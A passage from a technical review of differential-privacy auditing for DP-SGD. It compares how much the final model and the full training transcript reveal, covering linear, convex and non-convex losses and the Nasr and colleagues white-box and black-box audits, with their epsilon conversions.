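At any single step, the ratio still rises with x_t, so a threshold on x_t remains the best test. Across several steps, the plain sum is no longer optimal, because the logarithm of the ratio is not linear in x_t. A very high x_t is evidence that the canary was in that batch, and the logarithm grows without limit as x_t rises. A very low x_t is evidence only that the canary was not in that batch, which is usual even when the canary is in the dataset, and the logarithm never falls below ln(1 − q).

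With a noise multiplier of 1, a sampling rate of 0.01 and two steps, the plain sum gives the observations 4 and −4 the same score as 0 and 0. But the first pair raises the odds that the canary is in the dataset by 31%, while the second lowers them by just under 1%.

How much this matters depends on the noise. For a small sampling rate and many steps, both statistics are approximately Gaussian, and their separations are

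plain sum: μ ≈ q√T / σ

best statistic: μ ≈ q√T · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1)

The second formula follows from the variance of the one-step likelihood ratio, which Mironov and colleagues use in their bound. At a noise multiplier of 10, the plain sum loses about 0.25% of μ. At 2.62, the value Agrawal and colleagues used for a theoretical epsilon of 8, it loses nearly 4%, which lowers epsilon by a few tenths. At 1, it loses about 24%, although the Gaussian approximation is less reliable there. The plain sum is therefore a sensible choice only when the noise is heavy. An auditor can also compute it without knowing σ or q, and its nearly Gaussian distribution is easy to model, which Agrawal and colleagues exploit in their one-run audit.

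Sampling also makes the conversion to epsilon harder to get right. Nasr and colleagues tested a single noisy step with a sampling rate of one quarter. Three quarters of the observations labelled "present" therefore contained no canary gradient, so even a perfect gradient detector would miss most of the "present" observations at a low false positive rate. Their attack had higher error rates than the theoretical curves predicted, especially at higher false positive rates, and they concluded that a tight audit may need a carefully chosen threshold.

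The formula for Λ applies only when each batch includes the canary independently of the other batches. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) studies training in which an example takes part in exactly k of the T steps. The likelihood ratio is then an average over every possible set of k steps, and a realistic run has far too many sets to enumerate. The average can still be computed with work proportional to T times k, because the calculation at each step depends only on how many steps and participations remain.

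Other audits also use likelihood ratios. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) uses one to audit DP-SGD with shuffled batches, where the auditor inserts the canary's gradient but has no access to the code that forms the batches. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture ratio for canary users whose participation is hidden. If the auditor assumes the wrong sampling scheme or noise level, the score will detect the canary less often than the best score would. The audit is still valid, because any score can yield a valid lower limit if the auditor counts errors correctly.

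## What is lost in theory when the intermediate models are hidden?

Modi and colleagues think it is often more realistic to assume that an adversary sees only the final model, but standard accounting gives no separate limit for that case. An exact answer exists for one simple case, where the loss is linear in the weights. It shows what happens to the information in a transcript when the steps are hidden, and is useful for comparison with results on other losses.

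### Linear losses

A linear loss has the same gradient whatever the model's weights are. No real training problem has a linear loss, because it has no minimum and training would push the weights in one direction forever. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) study linear losses in *The Last Iterate Advantage* because existing audits get their highest estimates when the canary's gradient stays constant and does not depend on the other examples. A linear loss meets both conditions.

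Their theorem reduces the final model to a single number, measured in units of the clipping norm C. The adversary has to tell apart two distributions of that number:

with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

without the canary: N(0, σ²T)

The binomial term is the number of batches that included the canary, and the Gaussian term is the noise from all T steps added together. The proof goes as follows:

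1. Because the gradients are fixed, the final model equals the starting model minus the learning rate times the sum of all the batch gradients and all the noise.
2. Tell the adversary the starting weights and which other examples entered each batch. This can only make the canary easier to detect, and it lets the adversary subtract the other examples' gradients.
3. Reduce what remains to one number, as in the single-step proof, by projecting it onto the direction of the canary's gradient and giving that gradient its maximum length, C. Each appearance of the canary then adds exactly 1 to the number.

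No better bound is possible for linear losses, because in a model with one weight, where all the other examples have a gradient of zero, the final weight follows exactly these two distributions.

*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) had already stated the same result and calculated epsilon for one small case. With 128 steps, a sampling rate of 1/128, a noise multiplier of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, epsilon is 0.806 for the transcript and 0.291 for the final model.

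The number in the theorem is the plain sum of the per-step observations x_t from the previous section. With a linear loss, the final model reveals this sum but not the individual terms. The transcript therefore helps only an auditor whose statistic treats the steps unequally, such as the sum of per-step log-likelihood ratios.

### A worked example

The chi-square divergence makes it possible to calculate the loss of information by hand. Over runs without the canary, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1. The chi-square divergence is its variance over those runs:

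χ² = E[ratio²] − 1

If an observation carries no information about the canary, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as the ratio differs from 1 more often and by larger amounts.

At a single step, the ratio is 1 − q + q · exp((2x_t − 1) / (2σ²)). Without the canary, the exponential averages 1 and its square averages e^(1/σ²), so the mean squared ratio is 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). The noise is independent from step to step, so over a whole run these means multiply:

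transcript: χ² = (1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^T − 1

Someone with only the final model does not know how often the canary appeared, so the likelihood ratio is an average over every possible count. Squaring that average brings in two independent counts, B and B′, each with the distribution Binomial(T, q):

final model: χ² = E[exp(B·B′ / (Tσ²))] − 1

With 100 steps, a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.71 for the transcript and 0.043 for the final model. The canary enters one batch on average. Each time it does, it raises x_t by 1, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise, so the increase often stands out even though the adversary has to search 100 steps for it. The final model contains the same increase of 1, but the noise accumulated over all 100 steps has a standard deviation of 5.

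These figures are chi-square divergences. A transcript with 16 times the divergence does not have 16 times the epsilon, because epsilon at a small delta depends on rare outcomes, while the chi-square divergence summarizes the whole distribution.

If the canary enters every batch, B and B′ both equal T, and both formulas give e^(T/σ²) − 1, because the plain sum is then the best statistic for the whole transcript. So at a sampling rate of 1, no theorem covering all losses can guarantee more privacy from hiding the steps, since with a linear loss the final model already leaks as much as the transcript. Cebere and colleagues found the same with real networks when they inserted a gradient canary at every step.

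The table gives both divergences for four runs of 100 steps.

| Sampling rate q | Noise multiplier σ | Transcript | Final model, linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0173 | 0.0102 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.043 |

The second row shows that a low sampling rate alone does not create a gap. With heavy noise, an auditor cannot tell which steps included the canary even from the transcript, so adding the steps together loses almost no information. When both divergences are small, their ratio is about σ²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which does not depend on the sampling rate. The ratio is close to 1 at a noise multiplier of 10 and more than 13 at 0.5. The final model reveals much less than the transcript when the canary appears rarely and the noise at each step is too weak to mask an appearance.

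Small batches produce this combination in practice. Steinke and colleagues calculated both epsilons for an image classifier trained for 60 passes over its data, adjusting the noise to keep the linear formula's result roughly steady. The transcript's epsilon rose from 8 with batches of 4,096 to 14 with batches of 256, while the linear formula's rose only from 6.34 to 6.7. For two passes of fine-tuning the language model Gemma 2, the transcript's epsilon rose from 8 with batches of 2,048 to 26 with batches of 512, while the linear formula gave 6.0 for both.

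The separation in the final model is approximately q√T/σ. For a fixed number of passes, quartering the batch size quarters the sampling rate and quadruples the number of steps, so the developer can halve the noise multiplier and keep the separation unchanged. The transcript becomes much more revealing, however, because each appearance of the canary stands out more clearly. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the large batches usually recommended for private training may be unnecessary if only the final model is released. Their argument depends on how well the linear formula fits real training.

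### Guarantees for convex losses

For convex losses, such as the logistic regression loss, hiding the intermediate models can provably improve privacy. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) considers two runs whose weights differ by a distance d, for instance because one has just used the canary. Both runs then take the same T steps, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. The argument requires every step to be contractive, meaning that, apart from the noise, it never moves two models further apart. Gradient steps on a smooth convex loss have this property if the learning rate is small enough.

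Under these conditions, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two final models is at most

α · d² / (2Ts²)

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), so this bound is on a similar scale to the worked example. With T = 1, the bound equals the exact divergence between two Gaussians whose means are a distance d apart. T contractive steps therefore hide the difference at least as well as one draw of noise with T times the variance. The worst case is a step that leaves all distances unchanged, such as a gradient step on a linear loss, which moves every model by the same amount.

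Hiding the intermediate models protects earlier examples more than later ones. If training uses each of N examples once, one at a time, the divergence for the first example is 1/N of the divergence for the last. The last example gets no extra protection because no noise is added after its step. Feldman and colleagues suggest putting public data at the end, so that every private example has some steps after it. Unlike the benefit of random sampling, this protection does not require the developer to keep the order of the examples secret.

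Ordinary training passes over the data many times, and the 2018 bound then keeps growing with the number of steps. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the leak eventually stops growing if the losses are smooth and convex and the developer confines the weights to a bounded region. Let D be the diameter of the region, L the maximum length of a gradient, η the learning rate and s the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. Up to a constant factor, the Rényi divergence is at most

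(α · L² / (N²s²)) · min{T, DN / (Lη)}

The proof starts k steps before the end of training. At that point the two runs are at most D apart, however long training has lasted, because neither can leave the region. The last k steps can leak more information about the canary, in an amount proportional to kL²/(N²s²) by the usual accounting. Their noise also hides the earlier difference, leaving a divergence proportional to D²/(kη²s²). The two terms are equal when k is DN/(Lη), which is where the growth stops.

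That point can come very late. For 50,000 examples, gradients of length at most 1, a learning rate of 1 and a region of diameter 10, it comes after about 500,000 steps, while private training often takes a few thousand. In shorter runs, the bound is of the same order of magnitude as the one from ordinary accounting, and Altschuler and Talwar prove that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor over a wide range of settings. Their proof assumes enough noise to make a single step reasonably private. This fits the worked example, where hiding the steps made little difference under heavy noise.

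Privacy loss plateaus much earlier when the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount m everywhere. Each step then pulls the two runs closer together by a fixed factor, so old differences shrink quickly. Privacy loss stops growing after roughly 1/(ηm) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the developer does not need to confine the weights.

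These guarantees depend on releasing the last model itself. Some developers instead release an average of the intermediate models, and *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) shows that an average can leak considerably more. In its counterexample, the first k steps only add noise to the weights, and every later step resets them to zero before adding noise. For 10,000 steps and k = 100, the last model contains no trace of where training started. The sum of all the models includes the starting point 100 times, while the standard deviation of its noise is only about 590 times that of one step. If two starting points differ by one standard deviation of a step's noise, the expected sums differ by 0.17 standard deviations of the sum's noise.

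Researchers have since weakened some of the conditions. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) extends the convex results to less smooth losses. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) obtains a guarantee for the final model without adding up the privacy loss of each step, but still requires strong convexity. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, October 2026) still describes step-by-step accounting as the mainstream approach and the assumptions behind the final-model results as restrictive.

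### Why neural networks are harder

The loss of a neural network is not convex. It can have many valleys, and two models on either side of a ridge move apart as each follows its gradient downhill. The canary's small effect may decide which valley a run ends up in, and later steps then enlarge the difference, so the noise does not hide it.

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved that the leak levels off if the developer projects the weights back into a bounded region after every step, even for losses that are neither convex nor smooth. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, obtained a similar result by extending the argument for convex losses. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) gives further bounds for smooth non-convex losses.

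The formula in Chien and Li's paper shows how weak such a ceiling can be. If gradients change by at most M times the distance between two models, each step in the non-convex case can increase the distance between two runs by a factor of 1 + ηM, where η is the learning rate. Noise from later steps is progressively less effective at hiding the original difference, because that difference may have grown by then. If ηM is 0.1, the noise from an unlimited number of steps hides the original difference no better than the noise from five steps would in the convex case. The ceiling is therefore higher than for convex losses, and training takes longer to reach it.

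Asoodeh and Diaz assume either a bounded region or a strong pull of the weights towards zero. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks. Without such conditions, hiding the intermediate models provides no protection for some loss functions.

### Losses that store the history

Annamalai built a non-convex loss that turns the final model into a record of the whole run. The best possible test needs only the running sum of the log-likelihood ratios, which fits into a single weight. The higher digits of the weight store the running sum, and the lower digits contain the newest noisy observation. At each step, the gradient does three things:

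1. It separates the weight into the running sum and the newest observation by rounding.
2. It calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that observation.
3. It adds the result to the higher digits and erases the observation from the lower ones.

DP-SGD's noise could corrupt the stored sum, so Annamalai puts it in digits larger than about three standard deviations of the noise. Clipping could limit the large change needed to write the sum, so he divides that change among all the examples in the batch, each contributing a tiny gradient. This requires many examples, and his test used a dataset of ten billion zeros with a single 1 as the canary.

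He ran training 5,000 times with the canary and 5,000 times without, at theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The estimates from the final weight alone matched the theoretical values in both configurations, one with 100 steps and one with 1,024. He did not use confidence intervals, so the estimates are not formal lower limits, and some slightly exceeded the theoretical value. They should match because of the construction, which also rules out any theorem that hiding the steps improves privacy for every loss.

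Steinke and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a model that has as many weights as training steps. Their first construction stores the observations in the weights using a regulariser, a term in the loss that depends only on the weights, so DP-SGD does not need to clip its gradient. At every step, the regulariser multiplies the value of each weight by a large constant v and moves it to the next position. The canary and the new noise affect the first position, which the regulariser has just emptied. By the end, each position contains the observation from a different step, scaled up so much that the noise added later hardly matters. With v = 10, the variance of the noise in a stored observation is only about 1% higher than in the original transcript.

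The second construction needs no regulariser because the gradients of the other training examples maintain the record. These gradients cancel the noise in positions not yet in use and, if the canary appeared at the previous step, write a large value in the corresponding position. At later steps they keep rewriting the stored values to protect them from noise. The batch has to be large enough for the examples to do all this within the clipping norm. In 100,000 simulated runs, an audit of the final weights matched the theoretical epsilon for the transcript.

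### The size of the batch

Both Annamalai's loss and the second construction by Steinke and colleagues use many ordinary examples to overpower the noise. Cebere and colleagues studied the case where the batch is too small for that. Their model has a single weight, and the canary enters only the first step, followed by up to 24 steps without it. The adversary chooses the gradients of all the other examples in advance as a function of the weight.

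In this design, the other examples push the weight as hard as clipping allows, in a direction that depends on whether the weight is above or below C/2. This is the midpoint between its average values with and without the canary after the first step. The later gradients are meant to preserve the difference that the canary made. A batch of B examples can contribute a total push of BC at each step, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so the outcome depends on how B compares with σ.

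Cebere and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 16 examples, with noise multipliers including 1 and 8. When the batch was large enough relative to the noise, the final weight leaked as much after 25 steps as after the first. When the batch was small relative to the noise, the empirical epsilon fell over the first steps and then settled at a positive value. But in the convex case studied by Feldman and colleagues, the epsilon for an early example keeps falling towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

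The large-batch result is firm, since one construction that leaks everything rules out a general guarantee. The small-batch result is weaker evidence, because an adversary might find gradients that preserve the difference better. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch and so doesn't account for possible extra privacy in small ones. Still, typical private training falls on the large-batch side of this comparison. The image classifier from the previous section used batches of 4,096 with a noise multiplier of 2.62.

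A large batch makes such a construction possible, but thousands of ordinary examples would also have to produce the gradients it needs. Annamalai leaves open whether the usual neural network losses could behave this way. Cebere and colleagues note that an attacker who designs the network and its starting weights can make a chosen input produce nearly the same one-coordinate gradient throughout training. They think it unlikely that the same input could also steer the gradients of all the genuine examples as their construction requires.

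### The linear formula as an estimate

Steinke and colleagues propose using the linear formula even for neural networks, to predict what an audit of the final model will find. The formula needs only the number of steps, the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and delta, so a developer can calculate it before training. It is a proven upper limit for linear losses. For any other loss it could be too low, and the constructions that store the history exceed it and reach the theoretical epsilon.

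The formula can also fail in less contrived cases, partly because adding steps to a run can lower the value it gives. At a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 0.5, the chi-square divergence for the final model is 0.0054 after one step and 0.0027 after two. The second step nearly doubles the chance that the canary appears at all, but it also doubles the variance of the noise masking each appearance, which has the larger effect here. If a regulariser resets the weights to zero at every step, the final model reflects only the last step. The true leak is then that of a one-step run, which can be higher than the formula's value for the full run. Steinke and colleagues therefore also take the highest value of the formula over all numbers of steps up to T.

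Even the corrected formula is not guaranteed to hold for convex losses. It fails for a linear loss with a quadratic regulariser, a common way to keep weights small, which shrinks the old weight by a fraction at each step. With three steps, a sampling rate of 0.1, a noise multiplier of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, epsilon is 2.222 without shrinking and 2.182 if each step erases the old weight completely. If each step halves the old weight, epsilon is at least 2.274, about 2% above the value from the corrected formula.

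The halving shrinks both the noise and the canary's contributions from earlier batches, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the canary appears only in the last batch, it shifts the final weight by 0.87 standard deviations with halving and 0.58 without. If it appears in all three, the shift is 1.53 with halving and 1.73 without. Halving therefore makes some patterns of appearance easier to detect and others harder, and in this configuration it slightly increases leakage overall.

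Steinke and colleagues then compared the halving case with the corrected formula over a range of sampling rates and numbers of steps. The formula gave the larger epsilon in most settings and was never more than 3% too low. Their epsilon for the halving case was an upper bound, so it could slightly overstate the leak. They take this as evidence that the formula is a good approximation for many convex losses. For neural networks, the evidence comes from audits of real models, which have so far given results below the formula's epsilon.

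## How large is the gap when models are trained many times?

Milad Nasr was the first author of two studies, from 2021 and 2023, that measured how much an auditor's estimate falls as the auditor's access shrinks. The 2021 study suggested that seeing the intermediate models adds little and that inserting gradients matters much more. The 2023 study, which used better scores and statistics, found almost the reverse on its main model.

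### Six adversaries in 2021

For *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and his co-authors trained small networks on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records of online customers). The theoretical epsilons were 1, 2, 4 and 10, with a delta of 10⁻⁵. They began with a weak adversary and made it stronger in five stages:

1. API access. The adversary adds one ordinary example, chosen at random, and checks the final model's loss on it. On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical epsilon of 4, the empirical epsilon was 0.31. On MNIST, the adversary did little better than guess.
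2. Static poisoning. The adversary trains models of its own and alters an example until their average loss on it is high. This example becomes the canary, and the score is still the final loss. The estimates rose on all three datasets.
3. Intermediate models. The canary is the same, but the adversary takes the mean or the maximum of its loss over all the models in the run. The estimates rose only slightly, to 0.25 on Purchase at a theoretical epsilon of 2.
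4. Adaptive poisoning. The adversary inserts a new example at every step, designed so that training on it lowers the loss on another, fixed example. On Purchase at the same theoretical epsilon, the estimate rose to 0.37.
5. Gradient attack. The adversary inserts a gradient into weights that barely move and looks for it in the later updates. At a theoretical epsilon of 1, the estimate was 0.3.
6. Dataset attack. The adversary also chooses all the other data, so that ordinary gradients almost vanish. At a theoretical epsilon of 4, the estimate was 3.6.

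The low values are partly due to statistical uncertainty. In the API attack on CIFAR-10, the adversary detected the canary in 1.7% of the runs that contained it and wrongly reported it in 0.2% of the others. These rates alone give an epsilon of about 2.1, but the confidence limits for 1,000 trials reduce it to 0.31. With that many trials, even a perfect attack could not have shown an epsilon above 5.60.

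Nasr and colleagues repeated the dataset attack a million times and the others only 1,000 times, so the dataset attack also had far more statistical power. For every attack, they tried four noise multipliers and kept the one with the highest estimate.

They describe the gradient attack as almost tight at a theoretical epsilon of 1, where its estimate was 0.3. That seems generous, but the much stronger 2023 audit also reached only about 0.4 there with the direct conversion. At larger epsilons, the gradient attack's estimates fell further below the theoretical value. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that the earlier result for CIFAR-10 was less than 1 at a theoretical epsilon of 8.

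The 2021 study concluded that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence of models, and based this on the third adversary's loss score. It also concluded that theorists might prove better limits by assuming that an adversary can insert only examples, not gradients, because the fifth adversary, which could insert gradients, did better than the fourth. But the fifth adversary also measured the updates themselves instead of losses, so the improvement could have come from either change.

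### The comparison in 2023

The main model in the 2023 study was WRN-16, a 16-layer Wide ResNet image classifier. Nasr and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, it classified about 79% of test images correctly, close to the best private models of the time.

The white-box audit, which used Dirac canaries and the transcript, gave an empirical epsilon of 7.09 from only two training runs. The black-box audit, which compared 1,000 models trained with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 trained without it, gave about 1.6.

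The gap is easier to judge as a difference in error rates. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, an epsilon of 7.09 corresponds to a μ of about 1.5, and an epsilon of 1.6 to a μ of about 0.4. If an adversary set the threshold to make the false positive and false negative rates equal, each would be about 23% in the first case and 42% in the second. Guessing gives 50%, and the theoretical epsilon limit of 8 allows rates as low as about 20%.

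Both estimates use the shape of DP-SGD's error curve and a Bayesian interval instead of Clopper-Pearson limits. With Clopper-Pearson limits, the white-box estimate falls to 5.80, still far above 1.6. The number of models does not explain the low black-box estimate. When Nasr and colleagues clipped the gradients but added no noise, the same kind of audit returned values between 23 and 41, out of a maximum of 44 for that number of models.

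Sampling is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. In the white-box audit, the canary entered every batch that was meant to contain it, and the researchers added the effect of random sampling by calculation. In the black-box audit, the canary entered batches at random, as in normal training. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of hiding the updates from the effect of sampling when interpreting the estimate.

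### Other data and other networks

When the audit used gradient canaries and the transcript, the dataset and the network made little difference to its estimates. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, it estimated 7.12 for a smaller convolutional network (ConvNet) on CIFAR-10 and 6.94 for a three-layer network on Purchase. The estimate was also 7.12 when Nasr and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet on a CIFAR-10-sized set of images with random pixels and random labels. Across all four combinations of dataset and network, the estimates were 0.89 to 0.95 at a theoretical epsilon of 1, and 13.80 to 15.14 at 16.

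The black-box results varied much more. The estimates for the ConvNet and for Purchase were well below the 1.6 found for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. On the random dataset, the black-box audit found no leakage, while an auditor using gradient canaries and the updates estimated 7.12 for the same network at the same theoretical epsilon. This is the starkest contrast in the study. The black-box result doesn't prove that the final weights held no trace of the canary, since the auditor looked only at the loss.

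Nasr and colleagues suggest that model accuracy explains part of the variation. In the black-box experiments, the Wide ResNet classified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the ConvNet and the Purchase network had accuracies below 50%. A model trained on random labels cannot learn anything that generalizes. The pattern is suggestive, but the models also differed in architecture, data and batch size.

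### Is it the observing or the inserting?

Between the 7.09 and 1.6 results, the auditor loses both the transcript and the ability to insert gradients. To separate the effects of these losses, the 2023 study includes a middle case in which the auditor sees every update but can insert only an input canary.

On the Wide ResNet, this auditor's estimate came close to the theoretical epsilon for values below 10, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Giving up gradient canaries therefore barely lowered the estimate, but it fell when the auditor also lost access to the updates. This is evidence against the 2021 suggestion that limiting an adversary to examples would by itself give much better privacy.

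On the ConvNet, it also matters whether the canary is inserted as an input or a gradient. Input canaries gave clearly lower estimates there than on the Wide ResNet, although gradient canaries had worked equally well on both. This is probably because input canaries have shorter gradients in small convolutional networks, as Cebere and colleagues observed.

The middle case changes the canary as well as the access, so it isn't a perfect control. With the transcript, Nasr and colleagues crafted each input to suit the current weights. They saw no simple way to do this for an auditor who must choose the canary before training, so the black-box audit used blank and mislabelled images. These are weaker canaries even when the auditor has the transcript, so some of the fall to 1.6 may come from the weaker canaries.

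| Auditor observes | Canary | Data and network | Theoretical epsilon | Empirical epsilon | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Random example | CIFAR-10, small network | 4 | 0.31 | 2021 |
| Loss at every model | Adversarial example | Purchase | 2 | 0.25 | 2021 |
| Loss at every model | New example at each step | Purchase | 2 | 0.37 | 2021 |
| Updates | Gradient | Ordinary data | 1 | 0.3 | 2021 |
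| Updates | Gradient | Constructed dataset | 4 | 3.6 | 2021 |
| Updates | Gradient | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8 | 7.09 | 2023 |
| Updates | Gradient | CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 8 | 7.12 | 2023 |
| Updates | Gradient | Purchase | 8 | 6.94 | 2023 |
| Updates | Gradient | Random data, Wide ResNet | 8 | 7.12 | 2023 |
| Updates, first 250 steps | Crafted input | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Below 10 | Close to theoretical | 2023 |
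| Updates, first 250 steps | Crafted input | CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Several values | Clearly lower | 2023 |
| Final log-odds | Blank or mislabelled image | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8 | About 1.6 | 2023 |
| Final log-odds | Input canary | CIFAR-10, ConvNet; Purchase | 8 | Well below 1.6 | 2023 |
| Final log-odds | Blank or mislabelled image | Random data, Wide ResNet | 8 | 0 | 2023 |

### Why the first 250 steps gave more than all 2,500

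Nasr and colleagues extrapolated their nearly tight results for input canaries from the first 250 steps, because including later steps lowered the estimate. The estimate was also low with fewer than about 100 steps, but only because they had too few scores to be confident.

A canary gradient that shrinks during training would explain the decline. In the published procedure, the model always continues from the batch without the canary, so it cannot memorise the canary. But the canary is crafted from a realistic image by changing only the pixels, so it keeps its label. As the model gets better at recognising that class, its loss on the canary should fall and the gradient should shrink. With random labels there is no class to recognise, so the gradient should stay large, which would explain why the estimate did not decline on the random dataset.

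A made-up example shows how much the choice of steps could matter. Suppose that at a theoretical epsilon of 8, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.66, the canary's clipped gradient has length C for 250 steps and half that length for the other 2,250. The run's μ is then

1.66 × √((250 + 2,250 × 0.25) / 2,500) ≈ 0.95

The correct epsilon is about 4.1. An auditor who extrapolated from the first 250 steps would report 8, nearly twice that. One who used the average signal over all the steps would get about 3.9.

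The nearly tight estimates still support using the transcript in the audit. The first 250 steps are a tenth of the run, so with a full-length gradient their μ is about 1.66 × √0.1, or 0.53. That gives an epsilon of about 2.1, more than the black-box audit found in the finished model, without extrapolating to later steps.

Modi and colleagues had the same difficulty with input canaries in 2026. They tried to design inputs whose gradients would imitate a gradient attack on a one-layer network, where an example's gradient points in the same direction as its features. Inputs with a single large value, random inputs and adversarially optimised inputs all failed, because the researchers could not reliably control the size of the gradients from one pass over the data to the next.

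### Repetitions since 2023

In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues revisited part of this comparison by auditing the transcript of a similar training setup, but they used only a single run.

Modi and colleagues repeated the black-box half in August 2026 as the baseline for their filter. They trained 200 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with a blank image and 200 without it. At a theoretical epsilon of 8, the models reached about 70% accuracy and the empirical epsilon was 0.62. When they chose the threshold on separate models, the empirical epsilon was between 0 and 0.08, depending on the split.

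These values are lower than the 1.6 from 2023 but don't contradict it. Modi and colleagues had a fifth as many models, and these values come from the direct conversion, which usually gives lower values.

Their other baselines show how strongly a black-box result depends on the canary. For these they used the Gaussian conversion, a theoretical epsilon of 10 and small convolutional networks:

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
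|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| Adversarial image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Image along the direction in which the training data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

On CIFAR-10, changing only the canary changed the estimate sixfold. With a mislabelled image as the canary, the digit classifier (about 99% accurate) appeared to leak five times as much as the CIFAR-10 classifier (about 71% accurate). Most of that difference disappeared with the image in the last row. The low black-box estimates for the less accurate models of 2023 may therefore be partly due to the canaries.

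Starting weights also matter. In *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) used specially prepared starting weights and put the whole dataset in every batch. In many settings, they recovered most of the theoretical limit, measured as a Rényi divergence, from the final losses of 500 models trained with the canary and 500 trained without it.

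## Are white-box and black-box estimates comparable?

The audits behind the 2023 estimates of 7.09 and 1.6 differed in both what the auditors could see and what they scored. The white-box audit scored individual training steps, while the black-box audit scored finished models. Audits in different papers also differ in how they convert errors to epsilon and choose thresholds, and sometimes in how they define neighbouring datasets. Each of these choices can change an estimate as much as a real difference in leakage would.

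### One score per step or one per model

The 2,000 models in the black-box audit give 1,000 scores with the canary and 1,000 without. The step-by-step audit by Nasr and colleagues gets 2,500 of each from 2,500 steps.

The number of scores sets a ceiling on the black-box result. Suppose the attack makes no errors on 1,000 models of each kind. At 95% confidence, split equally between the two error rates, the Clopper-Pearson limit on each rate is the p that solves

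(1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, so p = 0.00368

At a delta of 10⁻⁵, the direct conversion gives ln(0.9963 / 0.00368), or 5.6. The Gaussian conversion gives a μ of 2 × 2.68, or 5.36, and an epsilon of about 36. The same calculation for other numbers of models gives these ceilings:

| Models on each side | Direct conversion | Gaussian conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 26 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 32 |
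| 1,000 | 5.6 | 36 |

Any attack on a correct implementation at a theoretical epsilon of 8 must make some errors, so the practical limits are lower. If the final loss revealed everything the theory permits, μ would be about 1.66. With 1,000 models on each side, the Gaussian conversion would then typically return about 7, and the direct conversion about 2.6 even near its best threshold. A direct result of 2.6 would therefore be consistent with the maximum possible leak. The published estimate of 1.6, which did not use the direct conversion, is far below 7.

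A white-box audit of single steps has no practical ceiling on its estimate, but each step leaks so little that sampling error matters. With 2,500 scores of each kind, the confidence limits add about two percentage points to each error rate, which lowers the estimate of the step's μ by about 0.1. At a noise multiplier of 2.62, the true μ of a step that includes the canary is 0.38, so the audit would report about 0.28. Over a full run with batches of 4,096 on CIFAR-10, this would lower the estimated epsilon from the theoretical 8 to about 5.4, even with a perfect canary and the best possible score.

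More runs can also raise an estimate, even if the attack stays the same. Pradhan and colleagues found that their estimates at a low sampling rate were still rising at 2,500 runs.

### The same attack, converted five ways

Nasr and colleagues applied five combinations of conversion and interval to their white-box attack on the Wide ResNet. The conversion based on DP-SGD's error curve works like the Gaussian one but takes the shape of the curve from a numerical accountant.

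| Conversion | Interval | Theoretical epsilon 4 | Theoretical epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Clopper-Pearson | 1.37 | 3.63 |
| Direct, with delta set to 0 | Katz | 1.65 | 4.17 |
| Direct | Bayesian | 2.65 | 5.07 |
| DP-SGD's error curve | Clopper-Pearson | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| DP-SGD's error curve | Bayesian | 3.73 | 7.09 |

At a theoretical epsilon of 8, changing only the conversion adds about 2 to the estimate, and changing only the interval adds about 1.3 or 1.4. If a reader compares the white-box estimate of 7.09 with a black-box result from another paper that used the direct conversion and Clopper-Pearson limits, the gap will look too large, because the white-box estimate using those same methods is 3.63.

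The intervals also mean different things. A valid Clopper-Pearson limit holds in at least a stated share of repeated audits. A Bayesian interval combines a prior distribution over the error rates with the experiment's results to give the range where the rates probably lie. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two may be slightly unfair, and that it is unclear whether the Bayesian calculation yields a sound lower limit. They also question whether the Katz interval, which limits the ratio of two rates directly, remains valid when delta is not zero.

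The choice of conversion can even change which model appears to leak more. In a comparison of the 16-layer network with a 40-layer version, the older conversions gave a higher leakage estimate for the smaller network, while the conversion based on the error curve gave a slightly higher estimate for the larger one.

### From a measured step to an estimated run

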